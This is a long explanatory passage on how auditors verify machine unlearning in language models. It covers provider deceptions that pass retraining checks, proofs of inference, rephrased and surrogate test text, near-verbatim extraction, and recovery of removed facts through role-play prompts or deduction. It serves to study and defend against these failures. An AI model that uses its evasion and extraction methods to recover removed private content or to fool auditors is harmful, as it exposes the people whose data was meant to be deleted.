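Zhang and colleagues describe a deception that a stricter limit ε on recomputation error does not stop. The provider retrains without the deleted data, but chooses retained examples whose effect on the model resembles that of the deleted ones. Every logged step is genuine, so the recomputation error is zero, and the backdoor test gives the same result as for honest retraining. The appendix to *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* calls this extremely difficult to detect. Another deception, which edits the old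 log, takes less computation. It passes a loose recomputation check but fails the backdoor test.

It is less clear how much selective retraining preserves. The table gives the models' F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, on the deleted images.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Honest retraining | 96.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
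| Selective retraining, best of several random batches | 98.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Selective retraining, most similar images | 96.3 | 82.4 | 94.6 |
| Edited log | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the selectively retrained models still memorise the deleted data, but only one of the six scores is clearly higher than after honest retraining. When the deletions were spread unevenly across classes, the best selective method raised the CIFAR-10 score on new images from 65.2 to 76.5. On the deleted images, the score rose only from 24.3 to 25.9, well within the variation between runs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a gap in verification than of retained data. With text, a provider might get a larger effect by training more often on paraphrases of the deleted post.

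*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against both ways of choosing replacement batches. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it retrained without certain data while keeping the rest of its data secret. Another safeguard would be to fix the order of the batches with a random number that the company can't choose. But the proof still needs an exact definition of the deleted data. For example, the company could prove that no training document has the same digital fingerprint as the post, but a copy with one comma changed would have a different fingerprint and could remain.

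### Proofs of inference

A company could also show the auditor a retrained model and keep serving the old one to users. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic, can prove which model produced an answer without revealing anything about the model's weights. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. A single H100 GPU produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, and anyone can check one in about 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.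 Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a provider might prove only a random sample of answers.

For unlearning, the fingerprint would link the other evidence to a single model. The retraining log would end in weights with a published fingerprint, the auditor would run the marker and membership tests on those weights, and users could check that their answers came from them. But the proof establishes only which weights produced an answer, so a company that never changed its weights could still produce valid proofs.

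If the company passes all these checks, it has good evidence for the data-level claim that the blog post no longer influences the model, but none for the knowledge-level claim. The model could still output the name of the woman's illness when a user asks about her, even if the answer comes with a valid proof of which model produced it.

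## Testing the unlearned model with reworded and derived text

An auditor can check whether a model still outputs the woman's diagnosis by questioning it or scoring it on texts about her. The forget set is a poor test, though it is the most convenient one, because most unlearning methods directly worsen the model's scores on those texts. A bad score there shows little more than that the procedure ran, and the model may still easily predict the diagnosis when someone else has worded it differently.

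In ordinary machine learning, developers hold back a validation set, examples that the model never trains on, to check whether it has learned something general. Jia and colleagues point out that unlearning has no natural equivalent, because usually nobody has a collection of texts that are close to the forget set but outside it.

### Fan fiction as a test set

Jia and colleagues used fan fiction as the derived text. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them. One of the novels, "Book X", came out after the model's pretraining data ended. They unlearned Book X with NPO, using the other 11 novels as the retain set. Then they scored each sentence of the fan fiction about Book X with Min-K%, a membership test based on a text's least probable tokens. They also computed an embedding for each sentence from the model's internal activations and measured its average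 distance to the 100 nearest sentences in Book X.

The further a sentence was from the novel, the more its score suggested that the model had not unlearned it. Jia and colleagues see this as a fault in the metric. They argue that a good metric should score fan fiction and the novel alike, because fan fiction builds on the novel.

A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning data included the fan fiction and the unlearning step did not target it, so a membership test that identifies these sentences as training data is correct. A distant sentence may also contain nothing from the novel, since "He closed the door and sat down" could come from any story. The experiment fairly represents a developer who unlearns a book and leaves its derivatives in the corpus, but it can't separate what the model learned from the novel from what it learned from the fan fiction.

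### Generating surrogate text

Most forget sets have no fan fiction to use as derived test text. Jia and colleagues therefore generate a surrogate set of sentences that a model could learn from the forget set but that are far from it in embedding space. Their procedure needs only the forget set and the model before unlearning.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set. If a sentence becomes more probable under the copy, the forget set helps to predict it.
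2. Have the original model continue a sentence from the forget set, which gives a first draft.
3. Search for extra tokens that move the draft's embedding away from the embeddings of the forget set.
4. Have the model rephrase the result, drawing each token from a weighted mix of the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the fine-tuned copy. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. Keep the sentence only if it passes three filters. Its gain in likelihood under the copy must exceed the lowest quarter of the gains in the forget set. Its distance to the 100 nearest forget-set sentences must be more than 1.5 times the average within the forget set. It must also be probable enough under the original model to rule out gibberish.

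The researchers generated surrogates for Book X, for a set of toxic online comments and for the biology texts that accompany WMDP. They applied NPO and RMU to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 18 unlearned models. The seven metrics were the text's likelihood, three membership tests, the model's ability to reproduce the text when given an optimised prompt, the likelihood after partly reversing the unlearning, and the likelihood computed from an earlier layer.

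Jia and colleagues compared the average scores on the forget set and the surrogate set for 126 combinations of model and metric. They counted a disagreement when the averages differed by more than half a pooled standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the two sets. This happened in 77 combinations, or 61.1 percent.

| Forget set | Combinations | Surrogates look less forgotten | Surrogates look more forgotten |
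|---|---|---|---|
| Book X | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology texts | 42 | 15 | 7 |

Eight of the nine cases in the last column come from a single metric, which adjusts likelihood for how well a text compresses.

Half a standard deviation is a low threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random surrogate sentence would look less forgotten than a random forget-set sentence 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for identical sets. The gaps for Book X were often much larger, up to 2.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to 94 percent.

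### When a gap means retained knowledge

A surrogate sentence can look less forgotten even if the model has kept nothing from the forget set. A language model wrote the surrogates, and the last filter removed the improbable ones, so a similar model may assign them high probability anyway. The 61.1 percent figure covers only the unlearned models and doesn't show how far apart the scores were before unlearning. The comparison also lacked a model retrained without any version of the content, which might score the surrogates above the sentences of Book X too.

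Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel also makes fantasy prose in general more probable, so a sentence could pass the first filter without containing anything from the plot. Jia and colleagues have some evidence against this, because when they sorted sentences from all 12 novels by topic, 90 percent of the surrogates fell into groups dominated by Book X. But the surrogates could fall into those groups because they share names and settings with Book X, even if they share none of its facts.

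The size of the gap also depends on the auditor's settings. When the researchers lowered the distance requirement from 1.5 times the average to 1, most gaps on Llama-3 shrank to less than one standard deviation, and some nearly vanished. The 61.1 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often metrics fail in practice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that a metric is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

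For the epilepsy case, an auditor could have people read each surrogate and keep only those that reveal the diagnosis. They would keep "The seizures finally had a name" but not "She dreaded hospitals." If the unlearned model assigned the remaining surrogates higher probability than a model retrained without any version of the post did, that would be evidence of retained content.

*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) stays closer to the original wording, making 15 neighbors of a text by replacing about 30 percent of its tokens with similar ones. It records the model's loss on each neighbor, and a small classifier uses 14 statistics of these losses to sort texts into retained, unlearned and never seen. The loss changed less when tokens were replaced in unlearned texts.

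Averaged over several models and test beds, the classifier identified unlearned texts with an AUC of 0.81 for the original wording and 0.72 for reworded versions. The best competing method reached 0.64 and 0.62. The classifier's results varied widely, from nearly perfect on some WMDP models to 0.54 to 0.58, close to guessing, on a model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. WMDP has no set of unseen documents, so the researchers used its test questions instead. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell questions from documents on WMDP, whereas all TOFU texts have the same form.

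A flat loss is a trace of the unlearning procedure. It can show that the model differs from a retrained one, but not that anyone can extract the content. The classifier also needs labelled examples, so the auditor must already know some of the unlearned texts.

### Copies with a word or two changed

For copyright, an auditor needs to know whether the model reproduces a text, but the usual test detects only exact copies. The auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copying this test misses.

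One example uses a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1. The model's most probable continuation has a probability of 0.1477, and according to the companion article *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (2026), it differs from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The usual test therefore detects no copying. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431, and a version with two small edits has a probability of 0.0671. Sampling from the model produces one of these three versions about 36 percent of the time.

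Near-verbatim extraction risk is the total probability of all continuations v within a set number of token edits, ε, of the true text:

p_ε = Σ Pr(v | first 50 tokens), summed over all v within ε edits.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the true one by at most two substitutions, which is too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Sampling is also slow. If near-copies come up 1 percent of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the true text. This takes about as much computing as 20 samples, and the real risk is at least as high as the total.

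A passage counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia text, 1.42 percent of passages were extractable exactly and 2.57 percent with small changes, so the exact test missed about 45 percent of the passages that the wider test found. Allowing small changes raised the risk for some passages from zero to more than 0.85.

These were ordinary models, and the undercount could be larger after unlearning, because methods such as NPO lower the probability of the original wording. But a summary of *The Great Gatsby* differs from the book by far more than a few edits, and the news item differs from the blog post by more than that too, so finding content in that form requires asking the model questions about it.

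### Reworded questions and the retain-only model

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 versions of existing unlearning methods and their own method, PerMU, on reworded questions. PerMU adds noise to the name in a question and trains the model to answer as it does when it can't recognise the name. They also included a retain-only model. The table gives the average length-adjusted probability of the correct answer for Llama2-7B and ten TOFU authors.

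| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
| Task vectors | 78.7% | 59.8% |
| Training to reply "I don't know", plus retain data | 87.1% | 65.4% |
| PerMU | 39.2% | 30.1% |

After gradient ascent, the probability was 69 points above the retain-only model's on the original questions and 48 points above it on reworded ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods typically erase only the exact wording, but the gap on the original questions shows that the methods had not erased that either. The researchers had tuned each method to preserve about the same level of general ability, which probably made the unlearning mild.

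Rewording matters for some questions. After unlearning with one method, the model gave the wrong genre for an invented author when asked the original question, but correctly answered "French literature" when the question was reworded.

The model in the table's fifth row has a different problem. Its answers to the original questions had a ROUGE score of 0.37, slightly below the retain-only model's 0.40, so an auditor who scored only the answers would pass it. But the correct answer's probability was still 87 percent. The model had learned to refuse, and anything that bypasses the refusal may recover the answer.

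### Reversed and indirect questions

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about real people and tested them with questions derived from the unlearned facts. If the fact is that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, they reverse it by asking who William's father is, or form a one-hop question by asking for the birthday of Charles's son. On one-hop questions, the 13 methods scored between 0.82 and 0.99 on ROUGE, while the retain-only model scored 0.49, probably because the base model's pretraining data already included many of these facts. The retain-only scores for reversed questions are identical to those for another question set in every column, which suggests a copying error, so the gap for reversed questions is less certain.

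*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning as an asymmetric generalization problem. The model has to forget a small set of facts however it is asked about them, and retain everything else it knows. The paper's test, SUITE, covers 25 facts about each of four subjects that models know from pretraining, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question names the disaster and asks, for example, how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reversed question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question leaves out the name and asks about "the disaster of January 1986".

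Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it. The table gives the percentage of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed. Narrow training used direct questions about the disaster, along with retained facts on related subjects. Broad training added reversed questions and a wider range of retained facts, but no indirect questions.

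| Method | Narrow: direct | Narrow: direct or indirect | Narrow: reversed | Broad: direct or indirect | Broad: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain data | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ (the paper's method) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who asked only direct questions would find that a model narrowly trained with RMU had forgotten 96 percent of the facts, but indirect questions bring most of them back. Peleg and colleagues found a likely reason. RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored the word in lower case, so it had in effect tied the forgetting to a name. In the epilepsy case, a method like this might hide the diagnosis from a user who types the woman's name but reveal it to one who describes her as the neighbour in the blue house.

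The reversed results are harder to interpret because the model can guess the answer. All 25 reversed questions about a subject have the same event as their answer, and a model that has forgotten the details may still know that Challenger was a space shuttle and guess it. Guesses also succeed more often because a fact counts as known if the model answers any of 15 wordings correctly. If each wording had an independent 10 percent chance of a lucky answer, at least one would succeed 79 percent of the time. The model learned these facts in pretraining, so there was no retain-only model for measuring the true guessing rate. Guessing is much less of a problem for an indirect question that asks for the number of seconds.

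Broad training reduced leakage for every method, though only slightly for RMU. It usually also reduced over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge the model should keep. After narrow training with most methods, the model could not identify the first letter to repeat in the word "Challenger". An auditor should include questions like this, because otherwise a model that refuses every question containing a name would appear to have unlearned successfully.

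### High leakage after near-perfect scores

A study that Microsoft Research publicised on November 30, 2026 seems to show a much wider failure. The researchers' own blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The figures are in the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

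The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two change only the prompt, and their forget quality fell almost to zero when the task grew to 20 authors. The researchers tested the other four, which change the weights, further on the 40 questions about two authors. They used eight styles of prompt, ranging from plain restatements to role-play and false claims of authority. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

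| Method | Forget quality | Leakage, all prompts | Leakage, plain restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 87.5% | not reported |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Elaborate prompts made little difference. Plain restatements drew out about as much removed content as role-play did, and multiple-choice questions drew out the least. Peleg and colleagues likewise found that once a test covered many wordings and question types, adding foreign-language and jailbreak prompts raised leakage by at most 2 points.

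Gupta and colleagues give no leakage rate for a retain-only model, so it is unclear how many of these leaks are lucky guesses. An unlearned model can have both high forget quality and high leakage if the retain-only model "leaks" too, which it might. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. The judge's scores also had a 0.92 correlation with ROUGE. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a retain-only model had a ROUGE score of 0.37 on reworded questions about two authors whose profiles it had never seen. If the judge scored such answers similarly, many would exceed 0.2.

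The judge also made outright mistakes. One model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The judge gave this answer 0.739, although the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. When a person checked ten answers, their verdicts matched the judge's on seven.

Guessing can't explain all of the leakage. Some answers repeated long sentences from the training data almost word for word, including a description of "rich visual imagery and sharp social commentary". Leakage scores for the same question also correlated only weakly between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. If most leaks were easy guesses, the same questions should leak under every method, though a noisy judge would also weaken the correlation. The study is good evidence that some content survived even when forget quality was near-perfect, but 75 percent is probably too high an estimate of how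 much.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 answers, about 3 percent. For this test, they counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE score exceeded 0.3. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic would score close to zero. That would explain why German had the most leaks and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

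### What a passed test covers

Suppose an auditor writes a large pool of questions about the woman, draws 300 at random and gets the diagnosis from none of them. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the questions in the pool would reveal it, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. This bound covers only that pool and the way the auditor put the questions to the model.

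Nobody knows how well the pool covers what people will ask. If every question in it had named the Challenger, RMU's measured leakage rate would have been 4 percent, and the test would have missed the questions that brought out most of the facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues similarly report in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that results vary too much between tasks to generalize well. An auditor can do somewhat better by drawing separate samples of direct, reversed and indirect questions and reporting a bound for each. This still misses question types nobody thought of and facts that a user could deduce from several harmless answers.

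A failed test can be more conclusive than a passed one. If the model's answer includes the woman's illness and the month of her diagnosis, and neither was in the prompt, that one answer refutes the content claim. If it includes only the illness, the auditor needs to know how often a model without the content would answer "epilepsy" by chance. A commercial model usually has no retrained version for comparison, but the auditor can put the same questions to the model about invented people. If it answers "epilepsy" just as often for them, its answer about the woman may have been chance.

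## Deducing a removed fact from facts that were kept

A model can fail every question about a removed fact and still supply the facts that imply it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Harry Potter books in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. After unlearning, a model may no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but if it still names Arthur as the father of both, a user can infer the relation from two harmless answers. Deleting every text that states the sibling relation, in any wording, would not prevent this.

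### Superficial and deep unlearning

Researchers formally defined the problem in 2024. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, and let R be a set of rules, such as "two people with the same father are siblings". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K and everything that can be derived from them by applying the rules any number of times. An unlearning method aimed at a fact k removes a set of facts U from K. Unlearning is deep if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R). It is superficial if the method removed k itself but k still follows from the remaining facts.

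A minimal deep unlearning set, U*, is a set of facts whose removal is enough for deep unlearning, with none to spare. Suppose K contains only the sibling fact and the two facts about Arthur. There are then two minimal sets, each made up of the sibling fact and one of the father facts. Two scores measure how close a method comes:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on the minimal set where that share is highest. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. A method that removes only the sibling fact has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes all three facts has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because it also removed the one father fact outside the minimal set.

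To test existing methods, the researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They wrote 48 rules for the family relationships and tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the procedure that Eldan and Russinovich devised to unlearn Harry Potter. None reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 once recall was at least 0.8. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family ones.

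A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. If a method leaves part of every minimal set in place, the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts, so only a recall of 1 strictly counts as deep unlearning.

### Supporting facts and the model's confidence in them

Outside a family tree, few facts follow from others by strict rules, and a model may have only partial confidence in the facts it has. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore recorded the model's confidence in each fact and used a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules.

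They treat each fact as a link between two entities. Starting from the target fact's subject, they ask the model about possible links to nearby entities in YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They keep the links the model affirms and repeat the process from each newly reached entity, up to three links from the subject. They then discard any links that do not lead to the target fact's object. The remaining links form the supporting subgraph.

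For each link, the model answers Yes, No or Unknown. Wei and colleagues rescale the three probabilities to match how often the model is right, then compute their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one answer has probability 1. They add a link to the subgraph if the model answers Yes and H is at most 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers.

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the subgraph with these entropies and rates from 0 to 5 how well the target follows from it. The forgetting score is the relative fall in this rating after unlearning. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, as the entropy rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits. But it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Together these facts strongly suggest the removed one but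 don't prove it, so a system of strict rules would have missed the connection.

Wei and colleagues unlearned 200 facts from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods across a total of 40 settings. In 33 settings, the forgetting score was at least 20 percent lower when the judge was given the whole subgraph instead of only the target. In 27, it was more than 30 percent lower. Some of these percentages are large because the starting score was small, as in a drop from 0.027 to 0.007. The average drop across the 40 settings was about 0.09 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The largest absolute drop was for SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set while holding it to them elsewhere. On Llama 3, its score fell from 0.959 with the target alone to 0.658 with the subgraph.

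Three PhD students rated 50 of the subgraphs, and their average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Each subgraph had 50 to 100 facts, and the students sometimes missed paths that the judge found. In other cases, the judge missed a step. Outside knowledge, such as who designed a Toronto landmark, could also lead the judge to rate an inference too highly. Wei and colleagues read the judge's written reasoning in 50 cases and found no use of outside knowledge, though that reasoning may not include everything that affected a rating.

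### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

If a target fact can still be deduced from supporting facts, a developer can unlearn some of those as well. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues published DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts), a method for choosing which supporting facts to unlearn. It works in three steps.

1. Search. The program asks the model for facts about the target's subject, then about each entity in the answers, until it reaches the target's object. It also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers, because a relevant entity may be active there without appearing in the answer.
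2. Prune. A language model discards paths whose facts do not together support the target. The program then drops any path containing a fact that the model under test does not confidently know.
3. Cut. Each remaining fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it. The program finds the cheapest set of facts that includes at least one from every path, and adds this set to the forget set along with the target.

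This small example uses invented confidence values. The target fact is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the search has found six supporting facts.

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.80 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.90 |
| Fred is Ron's brother | 0.70 |
| Arthur is Fred's father | 0.95 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.85 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.75 |

Three paths lead from Ron to Ginny: through Arthur, through Fred and then Arthur, and through Molly. The first two share the fact "Arthur is Ginny's father", so removing it and "Molly is Ginny's mother" breaks all three paths. These two facts are the minimum cut, with a total weight of 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65. Choosing the lowest-weight fact on each path separately would remove "Arthur is Ron's father", "Fred is Ron's brother" and "Molly is Ginny's mother", with a total weight of 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 2.25. With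 the minimum cut, the developer unlearns three facts, including the target, instead of seven.

This cut should also remove the fact of who Ginny's parents are from the model, although no one requested that. The cost function counts only the model's confidence, so it ignores how useful a fact is or how many people ask about it.

### The cost of removing supporting facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the method on the open models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They extracted 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books as a reference graph. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They compared unlearning only the targets, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with the cut. For Qwen, the three forget sets contained 100, 616 and 236 facts.

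The forgetting score here differs from that of Wei and colleagues. A path's confidence is the lowest confidence among its facts:

C(P) = min C(t), over all facts t in P.

A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise it scores the relative fall in C(P). The researchers average these scores over each target's paths and then over the targets to get the forgetting score. Local consistency is the share of nearby facts, 30 per target, on which the model gives the same answer as before unlearning. Each table cell gives the forgetting score, then local consistency.

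| Model and method | Targets only | With all supporting facts | With the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO plus retain data | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.809 / 0.790 | 0.687 / 0.905 |
| Qwen, NPO plus retain data | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |

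In the first row, removing all supporting facts raised the forgetting score from 0.387 to 0.999, but local consistency fell from 0.926 to 0.196. The cut achieved about a third of that gain with about a ninth of the loss in consistency. On Qwen with the same method, the cut achieved most of the gain.

The perfect score in the second row is misleading. After one pass over the forget set, Gemma's local consistency and its score on a set of reasoning problems both fell to zero. A model that answers "Unknown" to everything would get a forgetting score of 1, and Gemma may have been doing something similar. On MMLU, which was scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers, Gemma still got 0.738, down from 0.760. It therefore probably kept much of its knowledge, and a little fine-tuning might restore the rest.

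Part of the benefit of the cut comes from training on more examples. With 236 targets-only examples on Qwen, gradient ascent scored 0.871, compared with 0.799 for 100 examples and 0.926 for the cut. Across the five methods tested, the extra examples account for a third to three quarters of the gain. For every method, local consistency was also lower with the cut than with the same number of targets-only examples.

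The measured loss of other knowledge is also too low, because local consistency leaves out all the supporting facts. It would not change if the model forgot who Ginny's parents are. An auditor who wants to measure the full loss should also report how many supporting facts the model lost and what they were about.

### Paths that the search misses

The cut is guaranteed to break only the paths the search found. Suppose the search in the example overlooked the fact that Fred is Ginny's brother. The model still contains the facts that Fred is Ron's brother and that Arthur is the father of both boys, so the sibling relation still follows in two ways. Removing all six supporting facts would also have happened to break these two paths, because each uses at least one of the six. A minimum cut removes fewer facts, so it is less likely to break a path the search missed.

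The search found at least one valid path for 96 percent of the targets on Qwen and 93 percent on Gemma. But it found only 1,376 valid paths in total on Gemma, compared with 2,794 in the reference graph for the same targets, and 2,618 on Qwen, compared with 3,197. Decoding names from the intermediate layers helped considerably, since without it the search covered only 76 percent of Gemma's targets. Every target had at least one path in the reference graph, so for the 7 percent of Gemma's targets where the search found none, the method had no paths to cut and amounted to superficial unlearning.

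The reference graph has gaps too. Wang, Niu and colleagues built it from the novels, but a model may also have learned from interviews and fan sites. For a private person, usually no such graph exists, so an auditor would have to rely on the search alone or on a list of facts that the person supplied.

Searching for chains of links can also miss some deductions. If the model has learned that one of three sisters has epilepsy and that the other two don't, the third sister's diagnosis can be deduced by elimination. A search that starts with her and follows links towards "epilepsy" could easily miss this, because the deduction relies on facts about other people.

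Forgetting also weakened as the number of targets grew. With the cut on Qwen, the average score over five methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. SimNPO fell furthest, from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search covered fewer of the paths for the additional targets. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of having more targets, because they added targets in order of how many supporting paths each had, starting with the best-connected facts. A provider that tests its method on 50 facts has little basis for claiming the same result on thousands of requests.

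### Broken paths and failed deductions

In the example with the overlooked fact about Fred, a complete reference graph would contain five paths, and the cut would break three. The forgetting score would be 0.6, yet anyone could still deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The strongest surviving path matters more for deduction than the average does. A verifier would learn more from the share of targets with no surviving path, which cannot be read from the averages.

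The score can also be high when most supporting facts survive. If a model gets each fact wrong 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, a path of three facts breaks 78 percent of the time. This may help explain why unlearning only the targets scored about 0.8 on Qwen with four of the five methods. Another likely reason is that the targets were the best-connected facts about one cast of characters, so some probably lay on each other's paths.

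The score excludes the target fact, so a model would score 1 if unlearning broke every path but the model still answered "Ron and Ginny are siblings" when asked. An auditor also needs direct questions and a test of whether the deduction works.

That test depends on who makes the deduction. The model can be asked to make it through a multi-hop question, which requires several facts at once, such as one about the birthday of Prince Charles's son. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) built such questions from public databases. After NPO, Llama-3-8B had an unlearning score of 0.635 on direct questions but 0.406 on multi-hop questions. The paper's own method, which scored 1.000 on both, takes the opposite approach to the minimum cut by training the model to keep facts close to the target, so that unlearning affects only the target.

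That result is impressive if the concern is what the model itself concludes. But the facts that Dahal and colleagues deliberately keep may include some that imply the target, and a user could ask for these one at a time and combine them without the model's help. Wei and colleagues' method covers this case because a judge examines a supporting subgraph in the user's place.

The drop in accuracy after unlearning also depends heavily on the logical structure of the question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions with six logical structures and measured the drop on each. After unlearning with task vectors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 63.5 percent on chains of facts but by 27.6 percent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. After RMU, it fell by 87.9 percent on questions about what several subjects have in common but by 6.8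 percent on questions that apply a general rule to one case. A large drop on chains of facts is therefore weak evidence of a large drop on other kinds of reasoning.

These questions mostly test facts that can be deduced from the removed fact, while the minimum cut deals with the facts from which it can be deduced. In one example from the paper, unlearning was supposed to remove the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the test question is on which continent he held citizenship. A model can answer "Europe" from the name alone, so a correct answer does not show that it has retained the country.

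### Whether a deducible fact counts as retained

Requiring unlearning to prevent such deductions is arguably too demanding. If a removed fact follows from facts the model may keep, the developer has not retained the removed fact itself, and a well-informed person could deduce it too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* uses the term "latent information" for content that is not in the training data but that a model can derive from what it learned there. The paper describes this information as ranging from simple deductions to complex capabilities, with no obvious point at which removal should stop. *Breaking Chains* (2024), which tests chains of facts, also acknowledges that people may disagree about how many links to unlearn, because following the connections could mean removing more and more knowledge.

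For a private fact, the remedy depends on what the supporting facts are about. Suppose the corpus no longer states the woman's diagnosis, but the model can still report that she attends a certain clinic and that the clinic treats only epilepsy. The deduction is not evidence that her blog post still influences the model, since a model retrained without the post would permit the same deduction. But anyone can still learn her diagnosis by asking the model which clinic she attends and what it treats. The remedy is to remove the fact that she attends the clinic, which is also information about her. Removing the clinic's specialty would block the deduction equally well, but it would deprive other patients of useful information.

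The minimum cut would choose which of these two facts to remove based only on the model's confidence. This would often work well, because a model is usually less sure about one patient's visits than about a clinic's specialty. A developer could do better by setting the weights directly, low for facts about the person who made the request and high for public facts. The algorithm finds the cut with the lowest total weight for any choice of weights.

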